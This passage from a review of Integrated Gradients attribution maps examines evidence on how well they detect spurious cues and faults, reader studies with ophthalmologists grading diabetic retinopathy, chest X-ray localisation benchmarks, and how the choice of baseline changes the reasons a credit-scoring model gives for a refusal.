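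In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested plain IG. They pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. They compared each method's maps with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. IG scored 0.70, the highest of fifteen methods, though several others were within the margin of error. Expected gradients scored 0.63.

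Zhou and colleagues object that the ideal map may be wrong. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. The background is therefore sufficient for classification, but the network may still use the animal when both are present. A map that credits both could therefore be correct and still get a lower score. The test does show that IG highlights a large, informative background, which is a weaker result than the score suggests.

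IG did poorly on two other faults that Adebayo and colleagues introduced. When they mislabeled 10% of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a network trained with the right labels. They also compared maps of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing with maps of the same pictures from a network trained on handwritten digits. The two sets of IG maps had a similarity of 0.69, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was −0.003, so two maps can look alike to a person even when their pixel rankings are unrelated. The plain gradient gave almost the same numbers.

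### Cues that nobody suspects

People use attribution maps to find problems they don't already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They trained some networks on images in which one class carried a cue: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network used the cue, they added it to images the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

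The table gives the similarity between IG maps, computed with a black baseline, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue.

| Network and cue | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Relies on the blur | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The second row largely undermines the encouraging result in the first. On the dog photographs, IG highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network depended on it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would learn very little from it. The other methods had the same problem. Guided backpropagation found the tag most reliably in the networks that used it, but it also gave the most false alarms on the knees and dogs. Every method did badly on the blur, which has no sharp outline.

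A user who has only images without the tag is in a worse position, because no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of sound and unsound networks on such images, and for IG the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two separately trained sound networks differ. Someone inspecting a single network also has no sound copy to compare it with. The researchers advise explaining images that contain the suspected cue, for the class that the cue predicts. But a user who already suspects the tag can get a clearer answer than a map gives by pasting the tag onto other images and watching the predictions, as the researchers did.

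Not everyone accepts the general conclusion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations of sound and unsound networks when the cue is unknown, and argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) trained a model with a planted cue and recommends SG-IG-SQ because it beat plain IG on tests of faithfulness. SG-IG-SQ averages squared IG attributions over noisy copies of the input. Squaring removes the sign of each attribution and breaks completeness, the property that sets IG apart.

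### Faults that IG helped to find

Researchers have also used IG to find faults that nobody had planted. Mudrakarta and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, applied it to networks that answer questions about pictures, tables and passages of text. One network correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. IG gave most of the credit to words such as "how" and "bricks", and little to "symmetrical", so the researchers asked how spherical the bricks were, and the network still answered "very".

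They then used the attributions to design attacks. Words such as "in", "not" and "many" should not affect an answer, but some of them had large attributions. The researchers built harmless phrases from these words, such as "in not a lot of words", and put them in front of the questions. The picture network's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 19%, counting a question as lost if any of three phrases led to a wrong answer. Phrases without high-attribution words did much less damage. Attacks on the network for tables cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%.

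This evidence is convincing because it doesn't depend on IG being right. The attributions suggested which words to change, and the changed answers confirmed the fault. Sundararajan and colleagues also confirmed the flaw in their chemistry network independently of IG, but by examining its architecture rather than altering inputs.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used expected gradients to examine networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The shortcuts they found included the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, other annotations and the borders of the image, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. A radiologist would recognise all of these as irrelevant to the disease, so they are much easier to spot on an attribution map than a faint blur.

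These successes show that IG can produce good leads, but not how often it does, because researchers seldom report how many suspicious attributions they followed up without finding anything. The planted tags give some idea of the false-alarm problem, at least for images.

### Eye doctors with and without maps

The most detailed test of IG with experts concerns diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that the 2017 paper used as an example. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade the severity of 1,796 retinal images on a five-point scale. The group included five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one doctor training to be a retina specialist. They graded images in three conditions: without help, with the network's predicted grades, and with the predicted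 grades plus an IG heatmap.

| Measure, for moderate or worse disease | No help | Grades | Grades and IG map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cases detected) | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 72.3–86.5% | 85.1–89.9% | 84.9–92.5% |
| Specificity (share of others correctly cleared) | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 95.9–97.4% | 95.5–96.7% | 94.8–96.1% |

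Most of the improvement came from the grades. With maps added to the grades, sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher and specificity 0.6 points lower (last two columns), both differences well within the uncertainty. If these differences were real and 1,000 out of 10,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, doctors using the maps would find 12 more of those patients and send 54 more of the other 9,000 for unnecessary follow-up. Sayres and colleagues conclude that, for most cases, grades with a map were only as effective as grades alone.

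The average combines two opposite effects. Grades with maps improved accuracy for patients who had the disease (p < 0.001) but reduced it for patients who did not (p = 0.006). One plausible reason is that an IG map always highlights something. The attributions for a healthy eye must still add up to the change in output, and if the software scales each map to its own brightest point, tiny attributions can look as vivid as those on a real lesion. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes fixes for this kind of misleading display and tests them on users, with medical diagnosis in mind.

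The maps seem to have helped most with difficult images. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the same study with nine doctors and 1,804 images. For patients with the disease, doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the network's grades, and 61.5% with grades and maps. The network alone was correct 57.5% of the time. The margins of error were about 5.5 points, so the rise from 56.9% to 61.5% may be due to chance. Maps helped when the network was unsure, when the image was poor, and when the disease was advanced but its signs were easy to miss, such as scars from earlier laser treatment.

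Both kinds of help made doctors more confident and slower. Grading times fell as the experiment went on, most sharply with the maps, so unfamiliarity probably caused part of the delay. Higher confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and doctors were less accurate with the maps on healthy eyes.

It is harder to tell how far doctors simply followed the network. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that general ophthalmologists with help matched the network's accuracy, while retina specialists exceeded it. Copying every grade would also produce a match, so the first result is compatible with over-reliance, but the specialists must have added some judgement of their own. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), a Google blog post, describes an image with sight-threatening disease that two of three unaided doctors missed and all three caught when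 they saw the network's correct predictions. Cases where the network is wrong are more informative. A direct measure of over-reliance would count how often doctors accept a wrong grade with and without a map.

The retinopathy study has influenced at least one working system. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes NaIA-RD, which runs IG with 20 steps, groups the highlighted pixels into clusters, and draws circles around them for the doctor. Citing the study, its developers show the circles only when the network predicts disease. This avoids marking eyes that the network correctly clears, but a healthy eye that it wrongly flags will still have circles that seem to justify the mistake.

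A related experiment tested a network designed to be interpretable. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists graded images first without assistance, then with the network's prediction, then with boxes around the regions that contributed most to that prediction. The researchers warned them that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. A similar warning would make sense for IG maps.

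### Locating disease on chest X-rays

Scoring maps against radiologists' outlines of disease takes less work than a reader study, because a computer can do it. On 668 chest X-rays, researchers compared seven attribution methods, including IG, with outlines of ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. All seven located the findings less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps from a network's late layers, generally did best, but the highest point on its maps fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point the radiologists chose.

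IG's speckled maps do not form regions, so the researchers blurred them with a filter 50 or 100 pixels wide before measuring their overlap with the outlines. The score therefore depends on the filter as well as on IG. Like other localisation scores, it also penalises a correct map if the network relies on something outside the outline, such as the tube that drains the fluid. A hospital could use such a benchmark to decide whether to show IG maps to help locate disease, but not whether the maps explain the network.

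Even perfect localisation of lesions would leave out part of a diagnosis. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) use IG and Grad-CAM to examine whether networks follow the same grading criteria as eye specialists, a question they say had not been investigated. One criterion for severe disease, for example, is extensive bleeding in all four quarters of the retina. An IG map might highlight every haemorrhage without showing whether the network responds to their spread, number or total area. Removing the haemorrhages from one quarter and running the network again would be a better test.

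### Judging and predicting a model

Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2020 whether people could recognise a faulty model from its maps. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for identifying dog breeds. Participants saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. These were the median ratings:

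| Map shown | Sound model | Model that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| IG | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. People who saw IG maps gave both models the same median rating, so the maps did not help them tell a sound model from a faulty one. With each kind of map, most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many still would not reject the model. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The study is small, and medians on a five-point scale are crude, so the apparent advantage of the simpler maps over IG may not be reliable.

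The larger experiment from 2022 had 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions, but it tested SmoothGrad, not IG. When participants did not know which cues to look for, no explanation led them to reject the faulty model conclusively. When they did know, only the group using TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. SmoothGrad users gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 whether or not they knew about the cue. The same may well be true of IG, since it scored similarly to SmoothGrad on the planted tags, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

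Recognising a fault is different from predicting what a model will do. An experimenter could test prediction by showing two groups the same inputs and outputs, giving only one group IG maps, and asking both for the model's output on new inputs. None of the IG studies described here did this. The closest evidence concerns layer-wise relevance propagation. Adebayo and colleagues summarise a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which those maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. They also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

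So there is little reason to think that people predict a model's behavior better with IG than without it, although these studies don't rule it out. The retinopathy study, which is sometimes taken as support, measured how well doctors graded eyes. Doctors can improve at that by adopting a good network's grades, without learning when the network will fail.

Recent work has done little to fill this gap. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, compare IG with SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one input. They recommend IG for convolutional networks because it gives good attributions with fairly little computation. Their networks are small text classifiers, and they leave Transformers and user studies to future work. All the true articles in their data came from Reuters, so a classifier could do well by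 recognising the agency's style. The data would therefore be well suited to testing whether IG maps lead readers to notice a shortcut. The 2026 comparison of feature rankings with measured effects in language models, in which IG did poorly, tested the method's accuracy and not its usefulness to people.

### Reasons for medical and credit decisions

Developers nevertheless offer IG maps as evidence to regulators. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* presents IG and Grad-CAM++ maps that highlight tumour cells as evidence that the network attends to the relevant structures, and calls such evidence "a prerequisite for clinical trust and regulatory acceptance". These maps are not enough, because IG can highlight a planted tag that a network ignores and can presumably do the same with a tumour. A regulator would learn more from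 how the predictions change when the developer alters the tumour and the surrounding tissue separately.

In lending, the law may require reasons for an individual decision. Chen cites a statement by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that lenders who use machine learning must still give detailed explanations when they refuse credit. A lender could use attributions to list the features that raised an applicant's risk score the most, but the order of the list depends on the baseline.

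Suppose the risk score is 2 points for each late payment plus 0.05 points for each percent of the credit limit in use, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 4. An applicant with two late payments and 60% of the limit in use scores 7.

| Baseline | Late payments | Credit in use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, 0% in use | 4 | 3 | Late payments |
| Average approved applicant: one late payment, 10% in use | 2 | 2.5 | Credit in use |

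The model is linear, so the attributions are exact and there is no doubt about how it works. Both lists are correct, but an applicant would probably want to be compared with people who were approved. In that comparison, credit use is the main reason for the refusal, so the applicant might pay off most of the debt and apply again. With credit use at 10% of the limit, the score would be 4.5, and the lender would refuse again. The lender could have found this out before writing the letter by running the model once on the changed application.
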